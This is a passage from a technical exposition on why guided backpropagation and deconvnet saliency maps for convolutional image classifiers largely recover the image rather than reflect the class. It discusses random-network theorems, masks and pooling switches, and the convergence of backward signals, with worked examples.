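The plain gradient uses the same active filters, and their average still points in the direction of the patch. But half of the v's are negative, so the gradient subtracts about as many of these filters as it adds. Their average contribution is therefore zero, and only the noise is left. According to Theorem 2, the map with many filters is approximately a set of independent Gaussian values, one for each colour channel of each pixel.

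Nie and colleagues' proof of this contains a harmless mistake. They need the average of wwᵀ over the masked filters, a matrix that records the spread of the noise in different directions. In their appendix, they calculate it as I − x̂x̂ᵀ/2, where I is the identity matrix. This would make the noise weaker along the patch than in other directions, so the plain gradient would contain a faint trace of the image. They call this image information "buried" in the noise and argue that it is negligible for a large image.

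In fact there is no such trace. The error comes from how they treat the filters that the mask removes. A removed filter contributes exactly zero, but their formula instead places these filters at random on the plane at right angles to the patch. This adds spread in every direction except along the patch. The correct value follows from symmetry. Replacing w with −w swaps the active filters for the inactive ones without changing wwᵀ, so each half contributes equally to a total of I. The average is therefore

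E[wwᵀ · 1[w·x>0]] = I/2,

which is the same in every direction. Another version of their appendix leaves out the removed filters altogether and has no image term. Theorem 1 isn't affected, because filters spread evenly over that plane average to zero, just as actual zeros would.

A similar argument gives a stronger result for a single patch. An active filter w always has a positive dot product with the patch, but v is equally likely to be positive or negative, so v·w is equally likely to point toward the patch or away from it. Its distribution is the same as if the mask had kept a random half of the filters regardless of the image. Someone who didn't know the network's weights could therefore learn nothing about the patch from its contribution to the map alone.

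### Why deconvnet needs max-pooling

In deconvnet, the backward ReLU makes the class weights non-negative, so they can't cancel the filters. But deconvnet has no forward mask, so the filters point in every direction and cancel each other. Theorem 2 therefore applies to deconvnet as well.

Deconvnet's noise differs from the plain gradient's, however. Its sum of max(v, 0)·w doesn't involve the image, so its map is the same for every photograph, up to scale. The map also depends less on the class than the plain gradient does. The calculation used for guided backpropagation gives a cosine of 1/π between the deconvnet maps for two classes, compared with 0 for the plain gradient.

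Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already noted that, apart from the classifier's output, deconvnet seems to get its image-specific information only from the pooling switches. They demonstrated this with a network without pooling layers, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. When they slightly rotated the digit in the image, deconvnet's map didn't rotate with it. They described such maps as showing the average features of a class, which may be wrong for a particular image. Springenberg and colleagues used the same property to draw the patterns that the first three layers of their network respond to, by running deconvnet without switches or a photograph.

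Max-pooling after the ReLU changes deconvnet's result because it approximates a forward mask. Each pooling window contains one filter's outputs at several neighbouring positions. Inactive positions output zero, so if any position in the window is active, the position with the largest output is active too. On the backward pass, the switch sends the signal only to that position. In most windows, deconvnet therefore adds a filter at a patch where that filter was active, as guided backpropagation does.

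In this approximation, Nie and colleagues treat a position as winning if and only if its filter is active there. But only one position in a 2 by 2 window can win, while on average two are active. The argument needs only the weaker claim that winners are usually active. Active positions that lose receive no signal, so the sum contains fewer filters, but the remaining ones still point to the same side.

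Even the weaker claim fails when every output in a window is zero, because the switch still picks a position and deconvnet passes the signal to an inactive filter. If the four outputs in a 2 by 2 window were independent, this would happen in one window out of 16. In a perfectly flat area, such as a plain wall, neighbouring patches are identical, so a filter is active either at all four positions or at none. Half of the windows then contain only zeros, and the selected filters cancel because they again point in every direction. In a random network, deconvnet should therefore recover the parts of a photograph where neighbouring patches differ and leave noise in the flat parts. Nie and colleagues suggest that this imperfect masking might also explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet maps, which guided maps don't have.

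An earlier experiment supports the idea that the switches supply the picture. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) shows deconvnet reconstructions of a photograph of a horse from the third layer of a trained network. Many of the horse's edges were visible with max-pooling, but there was no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no winners and so no switches. Stochastic pooling, the method the paper introduces, picks each winner at random but favours larger outputs, and its reconstructions looked much like those from max-pooling. When every position had the same chance of being picked, whatever its output, almost all of the structure disappeared, especially if this was done in the lower layers. This last comparison is the most informative because it changed only the information in the switches, not the network or the backward rule.

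### Pictures from untrained networks

Nie and colleagues tested the theorems on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a tabby cat. Their random network had 256 filters of 7 by 7 by 3, which moved two pixels at a time. As the theory predicts, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while deconvnet and the plain gradient produced noise. When they added a max-pooling layer, deconvnet's map became recognisable too and the other two maps stayed as they were, also as predicted.

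They then replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, and all three methods gave noise. Each unit's "patch" is now the entire photograph, so p is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The formula for r gives about 0.05, so the copy of the image is a twentieth as strong as the noise.

Guided maps improved as convolutional networks gained filters and as fully connected networks gained hidden units. For the fully connected network, Nie and colleagues had to shrink the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels to keep the computation manageable. Even with 70,000 hidden units, that network produced a worse map than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The researchers concluded that local connections, where each unit takes in only a small patch, are a main cause of the crisp pictures.

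The formula for r suggests a somewhat different reason for the advantage of convolution. A larger filter has more weights, which lowers r for each patch, but it also places each pixel in more patches, which raises the quality of the full map. These two effects cancel. For the map as a whole, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly

√(number of hidden units / number of input values)/π.

The layer with 256 filters applies each of them at 109 × 109 positions, which makes about 3 million hidden units, or 20 for each input value. That gives a ratio of about 1.4, so the cat should be visible. The layer with 4,096 units has only 0.03 units per input value. Convolution helps because applying the same few weights at thousands of positions produces millions of hidden units.

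On this estimate, the fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units and the convolutional network with 64 filters should have given similar results. They had 5.7 and 5.1 hidden units per input value, which gives ratios of about 0.76 and 0.72. The convolutional map may still have looked better because its picture was larger. Any part of the cat covers about 12 times as many pixels in the larger picture, and a viewer can see past more noise when a shape covers more pixels. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of local connections from the effect of having more units. Doing so would require a comparison at equal image size and equal numbers of hidden units.

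### Bright and dark patches

The derivation produces a copy of each patch vector rescaled to length 1. Theorem 1's conclusion that the map approximates the image follows only if all patches have about the same length. Photographs don't satisfy this condition, since a patch of bright sky is a much longer vector than a patch of dark shadow.

The missing length can't be recovered from a single patch's mask, which records only whether each w·x is positive. Halving the patch's brightness changes none of these signs. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, study how to reconstruct a vector from such signs, which can determine at most its direction. They prove that, for vectors with few large entries, a modest number of Gaussian filters is enough to recover the direction accurately. Gaussian weights matter because filters whose weights are all 1 or −1 can't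 distinguish the direction (1, 0) from (1, ½).

A strip of grey pixels shows what this does to a picture. Let the left half of the strip have brightness 0.2 and the right half 0.8, and let the filters cover three pixels and visit every position. Rescaling each patch to length 1 and averaging the overlapping copies gives these values for the four pixels on each side of the boundary:

| | Left of the boundary | Right of the boundary |
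|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Ideal guided map | 0.58, 0.58, 0.46, 0.33 | 0.74, 0.62, 0.58, 0.58 |

Away from the boundary, the dark and bright halves come out exactly the same. Near it, the map has a dip on the dark side and a peak on the bright side. So even with unlimited filters, and without any training, the map would preserve edges and lose differences in brightness between large flat areas. Colours would survive better, because the proportions of red, green and blue within a patch are part of its direction. (Uneven overlap causes another, smaller distortion. When 7 by 7 filters move two pixels at a time, some pixels lie in 16 patches and others in 12 or 9, which should leave a faint grid.)

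Even for the simple network in the theorem, the map is therefore closer to the image with its local brightness evened out than to the image itself. This doesn't weaken the explanation of class insensitivity, because the rescaling is the same for every class.

### Deeper networks

In a network with more layers, the signals that reach the first hidden layer have passed back through all the layers above, so they are no longer single random weights. Nie and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, for a random network, these signals are still approximately independent Gaussian values with mean zero, like the v's in the simple network. Theorems 1 and 2 should therefore still apply.

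To prove this, Nie and colleagues write each signal as a sum over the units in the layer above. Each term is the product of a weight, the unit's forward mask and the signal arriving at the unit. The mask depends on the weight, because a large positive weight makes the unit more likely to be active. But a unit has thousands of inputs, so a single weight hardly affects whether it is active. They therefore treat the weight and mask as independent, which makes the terms average to zero.

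For guided backpropagation, this step fails. The dependence is tiny for each weight, but it always has the same sign, and the backward pass adds it up over every unit in the layer above. Theorem 1 relies on this effect, because if a filter's weights were independent of its mask, the active filters would average to zero and the patch would never appear. By the same reasoning, the guided signal sent back from the second hidden layer must have a positive component along that layer's input, the activations of the first hidden layer. For a dense layer with as many units as inputs, N equals p and the formula for r gives 1/π, so this component is about a third as strong as the noise, which is too large to ignore.

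Zheng and colleagues make the same objection, that the one-layer argument can't be repeated in lower layers because the backward signal and the activations are no longer independent once the upper layers have aligned them. They offer a different account of deep networks, in which the alignment builds up from layer to layer.

The plain gradient doesn't have this problem. Calculations for random networks commonly assume that the weights in the backward pass are independent of the same weights in the forward pass. Yang (2020) proves in *Tensor Programs II* that this assumption gives correct results for very wide networks if the output layer's weights are independent of all the others, have mean zero and appear nowhere else in the network. He also gives a counterexample in which this condition fails and the assumption gives a wrong answer. Under the condition, a weight matrix can interact with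 its backward copy only along paths through the output layer, where positive and negative weights cancel the interaction. The proof is about true gradients, so it supports Proposition 1 for the plain gradient but doesn't cover guided backpropagation. The backward ReLU in guided backpropagation removes the negative values that this cancellation needs, which suggests why the two methods differ.

The failure of this step makes guided backpropagation better at recovering the image, not worse. Suppose the signals at the first hidden layer leaned so strongly towards the activations that they were equal to them. Each filter would then have a weight of max(w·x, 0) in place of a random non-negative number. The average contribution would be

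E[w · max(w·x, 0)] = x/2,

which is proportional to the patch itself, including its length. Bright patches would contribute more than dark ones, and the flat areas in the grey strip would keep their different brightness. Real signals only lean partly towards the activations, so one would expect a deep random network to restore some of the brightness that a single layer loses.

Nie and colleagues' experiment with an untrained VGG-16 agrees with the conclusion of Proposition 1, though not with its proof. Guided backpropagation and deconvnet both reconstructed the photograph's fine details through all 16 layers, and the plain gradient again gave noise. The pattern was the same for the four other photographs they had used on the trained network. The maps differed slightly from those of the one-layer network with pooling. Nie and colleagues did not measure how closely either set matched the original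 photographs, so the experiment can't show whether depth restores the lost brightness.

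## Trained networks: how ReLU masks and pooling switches fix the picture

The theorems for random networks don't apply directly to trained ones, because training gives the filters particular shapes and makes the weights of different layers depend on each other. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that in trained networks, the information the backward pass takes from the forward pass determines most of the map. Nie and colleagues looked at which parts of an image trained filters respond to, and argued that the dense layers then combine the results in much the same way for every class.

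### Two inputs to the backward pass

Mahendran and Vedaldi treat the backward pass as a network that runs from the top layer down to the pixels and takes two inputs, the target and the masks and switches recorded in the forward pass. For each type of layer, they worked out the least information from the forward pass that its derivative needs. Convolutional and dense layers need none, a ReLU needs one bit per unit, and max-pooling needs the winning position in each window. They call this information the bottleneck because, once a neuron is chosen, any image-specific information in the map must come through it.

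In VGG-16, the record of masks and switches is large. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels produces about 13.6 million mask bits and 1.5 million switches, each of which picks one of four positions. Storing the photograph without compression takes only about 1.2 million bits. The record can't contain more information about the photograph than the photograph does, so many of its bits must be redundant. But it can still hold a detailed picture, while choosing one class out of 1,000 takes only ten bits.

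The record of masks and switches can be large without dominating the picture. Two targets can share every mask and switch and still have completely different plain gradients, as in the two-pixel network. The evidence that the record dominates comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that swapping neurons barely changed the picture. Their other experiments show which parts of the record, and which steps in the backward rule, produce it.

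### Eight ways to reverse a network

They combined four treatments of the ReLU with two treatments of pooling. The backward pass can apply the backward ReLU, the forward mask, both or neither. At a pooling layer, it can use the switches or simply put each value at the centre of its window. This gives eight backward rules, which use different parts of the record:

| ReLU step | Pooling with switches | Pooling to the centre |
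|---|---|---|
| Backward ReLU and mask | masks and switches (guided backpropagation) | masks |
| Backward ReLU only | switches (deconvnet) | nothing |
| Mask only | masks and switches (plain gradient) | masks |
| Neither | switches | nothing |

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied all eight to a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active neuron in the last pooling layer. Their original paper identifies the network as AlexNet in one place and VGG-16 in another. In *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mahendran (2018) says it was VGG-16 and adds two more photographs.

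The backward ReLU made the largest difference. Rules without it didn't recover the image's edges, even when they used both masks and switches. But the backward ReLU can only make visible what the masks or switches have recorded. If a rule replaces the switches with pooling to the centre and uses no masks, a given neuron has the same map for every photograph, even with the backward ReLU.

The masks made the pictures much sharper, while the switches helped only slightly. Guided backpropagation without switches still gave a clear picture, arguably crisper than deconvnet's with switches. This agrees with Springenberg and colleagues, whose guided maps were equally good with and without switches.

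The masks also concentrate the maps on the foreground. When Mahendran and Vedaldi started from the highest logit, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted foreground objects such as people's faces, whereas deconvnet, the only one of the three that doesn't use the masks, responded almost evenly across the photograph. Its poor scores on a later segmentation test fit this pattern. The masks probably have this effect because many units in the upper layers of a trained network are active only where they detect part of an object. The masks therefore block most routes back to the background, but deconvnet also sends signals through inactive units.

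A map can also look localised because a neuron takes input from a limited area, and pixels near the middle of that area have more routes to the neuron than pixels at the edge. Maps from the last pooling layer fade towards the sides, and this can happen even if the neuron isn't picking anything out. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a similar fade in a map made with random filters and no recorded ReLU masks or pooling switches.

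The eight-way comparison is limited to three photographs, with the results judged by eye. It also starts below the dense layers, so it shows how the convolutional layers form a picture but not what happens to differences between classes.

### How much of the image the record holds

To measure the information in the record, Mahendran and Vedaldi adapted a technique from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015). The technique leaves a classifier fixed and trains a second network, a decoder, to predict the photograph from the classifier's activations. Training minimises the squared error, so the best possible decoder outputs the average of all the photographs that could have produced those activations. Details that the activations don't determine come out blurred, and the remaining error indicates how much information is missing.

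Mahendran and Vedaldi gave their decoders the classifier's output plus the ReLU masks, the pooling switches or both. Compared with masks alone, the error on new images was 36% lower with switches alone and 46% lower with both. The error with both was 15% lower than with switches alone.

This ranking is the reverse of the one from the eight-way comparison, where the masks mattered more than the switches. The experiments test different things, since a trained decoder can learn new filters that make use of the recorded information, while the backward rules must reuse the classifier's own filters. The decoder's design may also put the masks at a disadvantage. Mahendran describes the decoders as the usual backward networks with trainable weights, so a mask can only delete values. If a decoder without switches puts each value at the centre of its pooling window, a mask can remove a misplaced value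 but can't move it to the right position. The 36% gap may therefore partly reflect how well this kind of decoder can use the masks.

Mahendran and Vedaldi report no result for a decoder that receives the output without any record, so their percentages don't show how much the record adds. Other experiments partly fill this gap. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders, which used no record, recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from AlexNet's logits, but the pictures were blurry. In *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016) gave their decoders the switches. The reconstructions were almost visually perfect from every layer of AlexNet, including the logits, with only slight changes in local contrast and colour saturation. On the higher layers of VGG-16, decoders with the real switches recovered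 shapes well, while those that always put values at a fixed position in each pooling window gave blurry pictures.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the activations preserve nearly everything about the image except the exact positions lost in pooling. But a decoder that starts from the 1,000 logits also receives the switches from every pooling layer, so the switches may supply much of the detail. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a decoder of the same kind could partly recover object shapes from the switches alone.

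Dosovitskiy and Brox found separate evidence that masks are informative. They replaced every non-zero activation in AlexNet's first dense layer with the same constant, which leaves only the information in that layer's mask, and the reconstructions hardly changed. Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more damage, even though the remaining values were correct up to a common scale. The effect appeared in a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, to classify images, but not in networks trained to reproduce their input.

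### The comparison with Fourier phase

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the record to the phase of a Fourier transform. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of brightness, each with a strength and a phase that determines where its crests fall. Keeping the phases of a photograph and replacing the strengths with random numbers leaves the edges recognisable. The result looks rather like the guided and deconvnet maps that Mahendran and Vedaldi produced from random positive targets.

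In this comparison, the switches store positions, as phases do, and the target supplies the strengths. The backward ReLU corresponds to getting the sign right. Reversing a wave's sign swaps its crests and troughs, just as shifting its phase by half a cycle does. ReLU outputs are never negative, and the backward ReLU makes the backward signal non-negative too, so the two never have opposite signs.

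A sum of four waves shows why the signs matter. The waves cos x, cos 2x, cos 3x and cos 4x all have a crest at x = 0, so their sum is highest there with any positive strengths, even random ones. With strengths 1, 2, 1 and 3, it reaches 7. If the signs of the second and fourth waves are reversed, the sum is −3 at x = 0 and has its largest magnitude at x = π, where it equals −7. Random signs can therefore move the peak. The plain gradient resembles the sum with random signs. It uses the same masks and switches as guided backpropagation, but its backward signals can be positive or negative, and it doesn't recover the edges.

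The comparison with phase is inexact because a wave's phase includes its sign, whereas the masks and switches don't contain the sign of the backward signal, which the backward rule imposes. If the masks and switches were a full counterpart of phase, the plain gradient would show edges too.

The Fourier transform is also the same for every photograph, and its phases and strengths together give back the exact image, whereas a network's record contains only what its filters respond to, which depends on training.

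Mahendran and Vedaldi's further claim that the record doesn't encode the intensity of activations is only approximately true. Trained units usually add a constant before the ReLU. If the constant is −0.1, a unit that measures the difference between two neighbouring pixels is active for a difference of 0.6 and inactive for one of 0.05. Unlike Fourier phase, its mask therefore separates strong edges from faint ones.

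### What trained filters let through

Nie and colleagues note that trained filters are much less varied than random ones. Many first-layer filters detect edges. If every filter is inactive on an image patch, the patch is in what they call a dead zone, and the forward masks block any signal returning to it from the upper layers.

The grey strip from the previous section shows the effect. Its left half has brightness 0.2 and its right half 0.8. Random filters covering three pixels kept the flat areas at 0.58 on both sides. Replace them with two edge filters covering two pixels each, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with no added constants. In the flat areas both filters output zero, so neither is active. At the boundary, the first filter outputs 0.6. If the backward signal there has a positive value v, the guided map for the four pixels on each side is

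0, 0, 0, −v | v, 0, 0, 0.

The flat areas have disappeared, leaving only the edge, which has the right polarity (negative on the dark side and positive on the bright side). A negative backward signal would reverse the edge's polarity in the plain gradient, while guided backpropagation would show nothing.

Higher layers respond to more complicated patterns and remove more of the picture. An edge on a blade of grass might activate a first-layer filter but no higher unit that passes a signal to the dense layers. Nie and colleagues say only patches with an "active path" to the class logit appear in the final map.

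Filtering explains why the map is incomplete, but not why it is the same for every class. Suppose the strip has two edges, and a class weight multiplies the filter's output at each edge. If the left and right weights are 1 and −1 for class A, and −1 and 1 for class B, guided backpropagation shows the left edge for A and the right edge for B, even though both maps use the same masks. We still need to explain why the backward signals for two classes don't select different edges in a trained network.

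### Whether the dense layers merge the classes

Nie and colleagues looked for that step in the first dense layer of VGG-16, where each unit has 25,088 incoming weights. They plotted histograms of the weights for two units, the 26th and the 44th. The histograms were very similar, roughly Gaussian with a small spread. They concluded that any two units in the layer have nearly the same guided map. A class's map would then be a sum of near-identical pictures, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Changing the class would change these multipliers, but this would mostly affect the map's overall scale, which rescaling removes.

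Similar histograms don't support this conclusion, because a histogram counts values without showing which inputs they belong to. The weight vectors (1, −1, 2, −2) and (−2, 2, −1, 1) have identical histograms, but their cosine is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. After the backward ReLU they become (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), which have no nonzero positions in common.

The argument also wrongly adds up the guided maps of separate units, because the backward pass adds the units' signals before rectifying them. In the example, rectifying each vector and then adding gives (1, 2, 2, 1). Adding first gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), which becomes (0, 1, 1, 0) after rectification. The order wouldn't matter if all the units had the same weights, but the histograms don't establish that.

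One can estimate what similar histograms alone would imply by assuming that the dense layers' weights are independent Gaussian numbers. If two signals have an angle θ between them, setting their negative values to zero changes the cosine from cos θ to

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

The backward signals for two classes start from unrelated weights, so the cosine between them is initially 0. Passing the signals back through a wide random layer leaves the cosine roughly unchanged, and each backward ReLU raises it. The calculated cosine is 0.32 after the backward ReLU in the second dense layer, 0.49 after the one in the first dense layer, and 0.60 after the one in the last convolutional layer. The calculation ignores the fact that the weights of active units tend to point towards their input, which would raise these numbers somewhat. Without the backward ReLU, the expected cosine stays at 0.

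The classes become more alike on the way down through the dense layers, but their correlation of 0.60 is still far below the 0.99 that Li and colleagues found between finished maps. Either the trained dense weights are much more alike than independent numbers would be, or the convolutional layers add most of the remaining similarity. Two histograms aren't enough to test Nie and colleagues' claim. A direct test would compare the guided maps of many pairs of first-dense-layer units.

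### Networks with some layers left random

Nie and colleagues' experiments with partly trained networks are better evidence than the histograms. They loaded trained weights into a random VGG-16, starting from the bottom layers. Each additional stage of trained convolutional layers removed more of the detail that the fully random network had kept, while the trained dense layers made almost no difference.

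The dense layers contain about 124 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights, including all the class-specific ones. Randomising them leaves every mask and switch in the convolutional layers unchanged, because those layers come first in the forward pass. Only the signal passed back from the dense layers changes. The experiment therefore resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's use of a random mixture of neurons as the target, and it has the same result. It also shows that the map doesn't require a trained classifier at the top, which later tests with cascading randomisation examine further.

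In another experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights into every layer of VGG-16 except one, which they gave random weights. The result depended on which layer was random:

| Random layer | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | blurry |
| First layer of the third convolutional stage | clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth convolutional stage | clean, without the background |

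They concluded that earlier convolutional layers have more influence on the map than later ones, and found the same pattern with other photographs.

Randomising the first layer in this experiment also changes the masks and switches throughout the network, because every layer above it receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Randomising a layer in the fifth stage leaves the masks and switches of the first four stages intact. The greater influence of the early layers therefore combines a direct effect, since the backward signal passes through their filters last, with an indirect effect through the masks and switches above them. To separate the two, one could run the forward pass with trained weights, keep the resulting masks and switches, and randomise a layer's filters only in the backward pass.

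### Edge detectors and grid textures

If a trained network mostly filters the image, a much simpler filter might give a similar picture. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps from the trained VGG-16 with a detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbor from the pixel itself. It uses no network and no class, but on three photographs its pictures looked very similar to the guided maps at first glance. They differed mainly in the background, because the detector marked every horizontal change in brightness while guided backpropagation left out some background patches.

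The similarity supports the idea that much of a guided map's crispness comes from edges in the photograph. The two procedures still aren't equivalent, because the missing background depends on what the convolutional layers have learned. They can also treat contrast differently. On the grey strip, the edge detector outputs the size of the step, so its output falls from 0.6 to 0.3 if the step does. The one-layer guided map outputs v in both cases.

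Nie and colleagues found broadly similar results on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with both trained and random weights. ResNet-50's only dense layer is the one that produces the logits, so the main pattern doesn't depend on VGG-16's large dense layers.

The grid-like textures in the ResNet-50 maps may come from the skip connections, as Nie and colleagues suggested, or from the strides. ResNet-50's first filters are 7 by 7 and move two pixels at a time, which should leave a faint grid even in a one-layer network. In the original ResNet-50 design, some later 1 by 1 filters also move two positions at a time. They read only one position in four, so the backward pass can return a signal only to those positions. VGG-16's convolutions avoid both problems because they move one position at a time. Removing the skip connections while keeping the strides would show which explanation is right.

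### What "partial" recovery means

Nie and colleagues say that guided backpropagation and deconvnet do partial image recovery and are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The image recovery description fits the experiments well, especially for guided backpropagation. The map contains the parts of the photograph that the trained convolutional filters let through, and it depends much more on those filters than on the target.

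The second description is slightly overstated. The classifier computes its scores from the convolutional layers' output, so the map does describe the information available to it. If no active path connects a pixel to the dense layers, the guided map and the plain gradient for every class are both zero at that pixel, and a small enough change to it can't affect any score.

Readers can infer less from a bright area. Suppose a photograph shows a dog behind a fence, and the fence appears crisply in the guided map for "dog". The convolutional filters responded to the fence, but through the dense layers that response could have raised the "dog" score, lowered it or had no effect. Replacing the dense layers with random ones barely alters the map, so we can't tell from the map which happened.

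## Competing explanations of why the upper layers lose their influence

With random dense weights, the backward signals for two classes would have a cosine similarity of about 0.60 at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. In a trained network, the final guided backpropagation maps for two classes have a correlation of 0.99. Researchers have proposed three causes for the extra similarity: non-negative matrices in the backward pass, the removal of negative terms, and the masks and switches that all classes share.

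Under all three backward rules, doubling the signal at one layer doubles everything below it. So if the "cat" and "dog" signals point in the same direction at even one layer, their maps are identical after rescaling, whatever the lower layers do. Explaining class insensitivity therefore requires explaining why the directions merge, which is a separate question from what the merged signal looks like at the pixels.

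### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues studied a wide range of modified backward rules, and their main theorem concerns a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the class score among the units of one layer after another until it reaches the pixels. Under its z⁺ rule, a unit j with relevance R passes this amount to input i:

R · xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺

Here x is an input's activation and w⁺ is a weight with negative values replaced by zero. Each unit distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For a given image, one backward step therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix that has no negative entries and whose columns each add up to 1.

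Suppose every layer has the same two-by-two matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and start with all the relevance on one unit for "cat" and on the other for "dog":

| Layers passed | Cat | Dog | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 33° |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 10° |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 3° |

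Each step produces a non-negative combination of the matrix's columns, so the result lies in the cone between them. The next matrix maps this cone into a narrower one. Both signals approach (0.571, 0.429), and the product of the matrices approaches a matrix with that vector in both columns. Such a matrix has rank 1, so it sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, and the target can change only the strength of the map.

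Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. These conditions exclude the identity matrix, which is non-negative but leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged however many times it is applied. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only when they have no positive entry in the same row, so the last condition requires any two upper units to share at least one lower unit.

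### Measuring the convergence

The theorem describes an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence to measure how closely real networks approach the theorem's limit. They keep the image and the network fixed, replace the backward signal at an upper layer with two random vectors, and propagate both down. At each layer, they calculate the cosine between the two results. A rank-1 matrix would give a cosine of 1 (or −1 if the two results have opposite signs).

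This shows where in the network the signals merge, which a comparison of finished maps can't. Using random vectors also avoids having to choose which classes to compare, a choice that could bias the result towards similar or dissimilar classes.

The cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, including guided backpropagation and deconvnet. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which measures changes from a reference input, and LRP's z rule, which keeps the signs of the contributions. Convergence was also weaker on VGG-16 for LRP α5β4, which gives negative contributions almost as much weight as positive ones. The z rule is an especially useful comparison because its map is equivalent to the plain gradient multiplied by the input, and it uses the same network and forward pass as the rules that converged.

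Two signals with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are still about 8 degrees apart, so the part of one that differs from the other is about 14% as long as the part they share. This difference is too small to see in a picture, but later contrastive methods recover it by subtracting one class's map from another's.

### Signed weights and the backward ReLU

The theorem concerns products of non-negative matrices and therefore doesn't explain the high cosines for guided backpropagation and deconvnet. Both methods multiply by the network's actual weights, about half of which may be negative, and then set negative results to zero, so the backward pass as a whole isn't a product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues recognise this and treat guided backpropagation, deconvnet and the related method RectGrad as non-linear methods that fail in a different way.

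A small example shows how much the signs matter. Suppose every layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). This matrix is a rotation, so the signals for two classes that start at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), stay at right angles through any number of layers. With a backward ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero after each multiplication, the signals after one layer are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. After two layers, they are (0, 0.96) and (0, 0.36), which point in the same direction.

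The backward ReLU makes the signals non-negative, even though some weights are negative. Non-negative vectors can't be more than 90 degrees apart, and random mixing followed by another ReLU brings them closer still. Random weights should therefore make the signals converge, but this isn't guaranteed for all weights, since identity matrices keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart.

*A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (Nachum, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) describes the corresponding effect in the forward pass. A random linear layer preserves the angle between two inputs, but a random dense layer with a ReLU shrinks it according to a known formula. The same formula gave 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 for the first three backward ReLUs of VGG-16. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) follows the forward-pass shrinkage through many layers.

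For deconvnet in a wide random dense network, this calculation needs no approximation about masks, because deconvnet doesn't use masks. Each backward layer applies new random weights and a ReLU. VGG-16 has 15 layers with ReLUs. In a dense network of that depth, the cosine between two classes would reach 0.92, and reaching 0.99 would take more than 50 layers.

Convolutional layers are less predictable than dense ones. Nachum and colleagues prove that a random convolutional layer with a ReLU changes a cosine ρ to a value between max(ρ, 0) and (1 + ρ)/2. When they fed pairs of images through one such layer, the cosine hardly changed for photographs but followed the formula for dense layers for correlated noise patterns. They attribute the difference to the large areas of nearly uniform colour in photographs. Backward signals could behave like either the photographs or the noise. If two of them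 leave the dense layers with a cosine of 0.49, the bounds imply that their cosine after 13 convolutional layers could be anywhere from 0.49 to almost 1.

Rectification can therefore account for much of the merging, but the theory for random weights doesn't explain why trained networks reach 0.99. It also doesn't predict which direction the signals converge to.

### Alignment with the activations

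Zheng and colleagues propose that the common direction is the direction of the network's activations. They call a backward signal aligned with a layer if it points in the same direction as that layer's activations for the image. At the bottom of the network, the activations are the pixels, so an aligned map resembles the photograph. On their account, guided backpropagation, RectGrad and several forms of LRP all produce alignment because they follow a negative filtering rule, which discards negative terms and combines the weights of active units.

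They prove that this works under either of two conditions on the weights. One theorem assumes isotropic weights, which are equally likely to point in any direction. Gaussian weights are one example. Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation recovers the image extends to isotropic weights because it depends on the directions of the filters, not on the exact distribution of their lengths.

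The other theorem assumes orthogonal weights of equal norm, meaning that the units' weight vectors are at right angles and have the same length. They then act like the axes of a rotated coordinate system. Take two units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and an input of (1, 3). Their activations are 3 and 1. If the backward signal is also (3, 1), the layer returns 3·(0.6, 0.8) + 1·(−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 3), which is exactly the input. If the signal is (1, 1), its cosine with the activations is 0.89, and the cosine between the returned vector and the input is 0.89 too. So alignment at the top of the layer passes to the bottom. (Some of it is lost when units are inactive, because the active ones then respond to only part of the input.)

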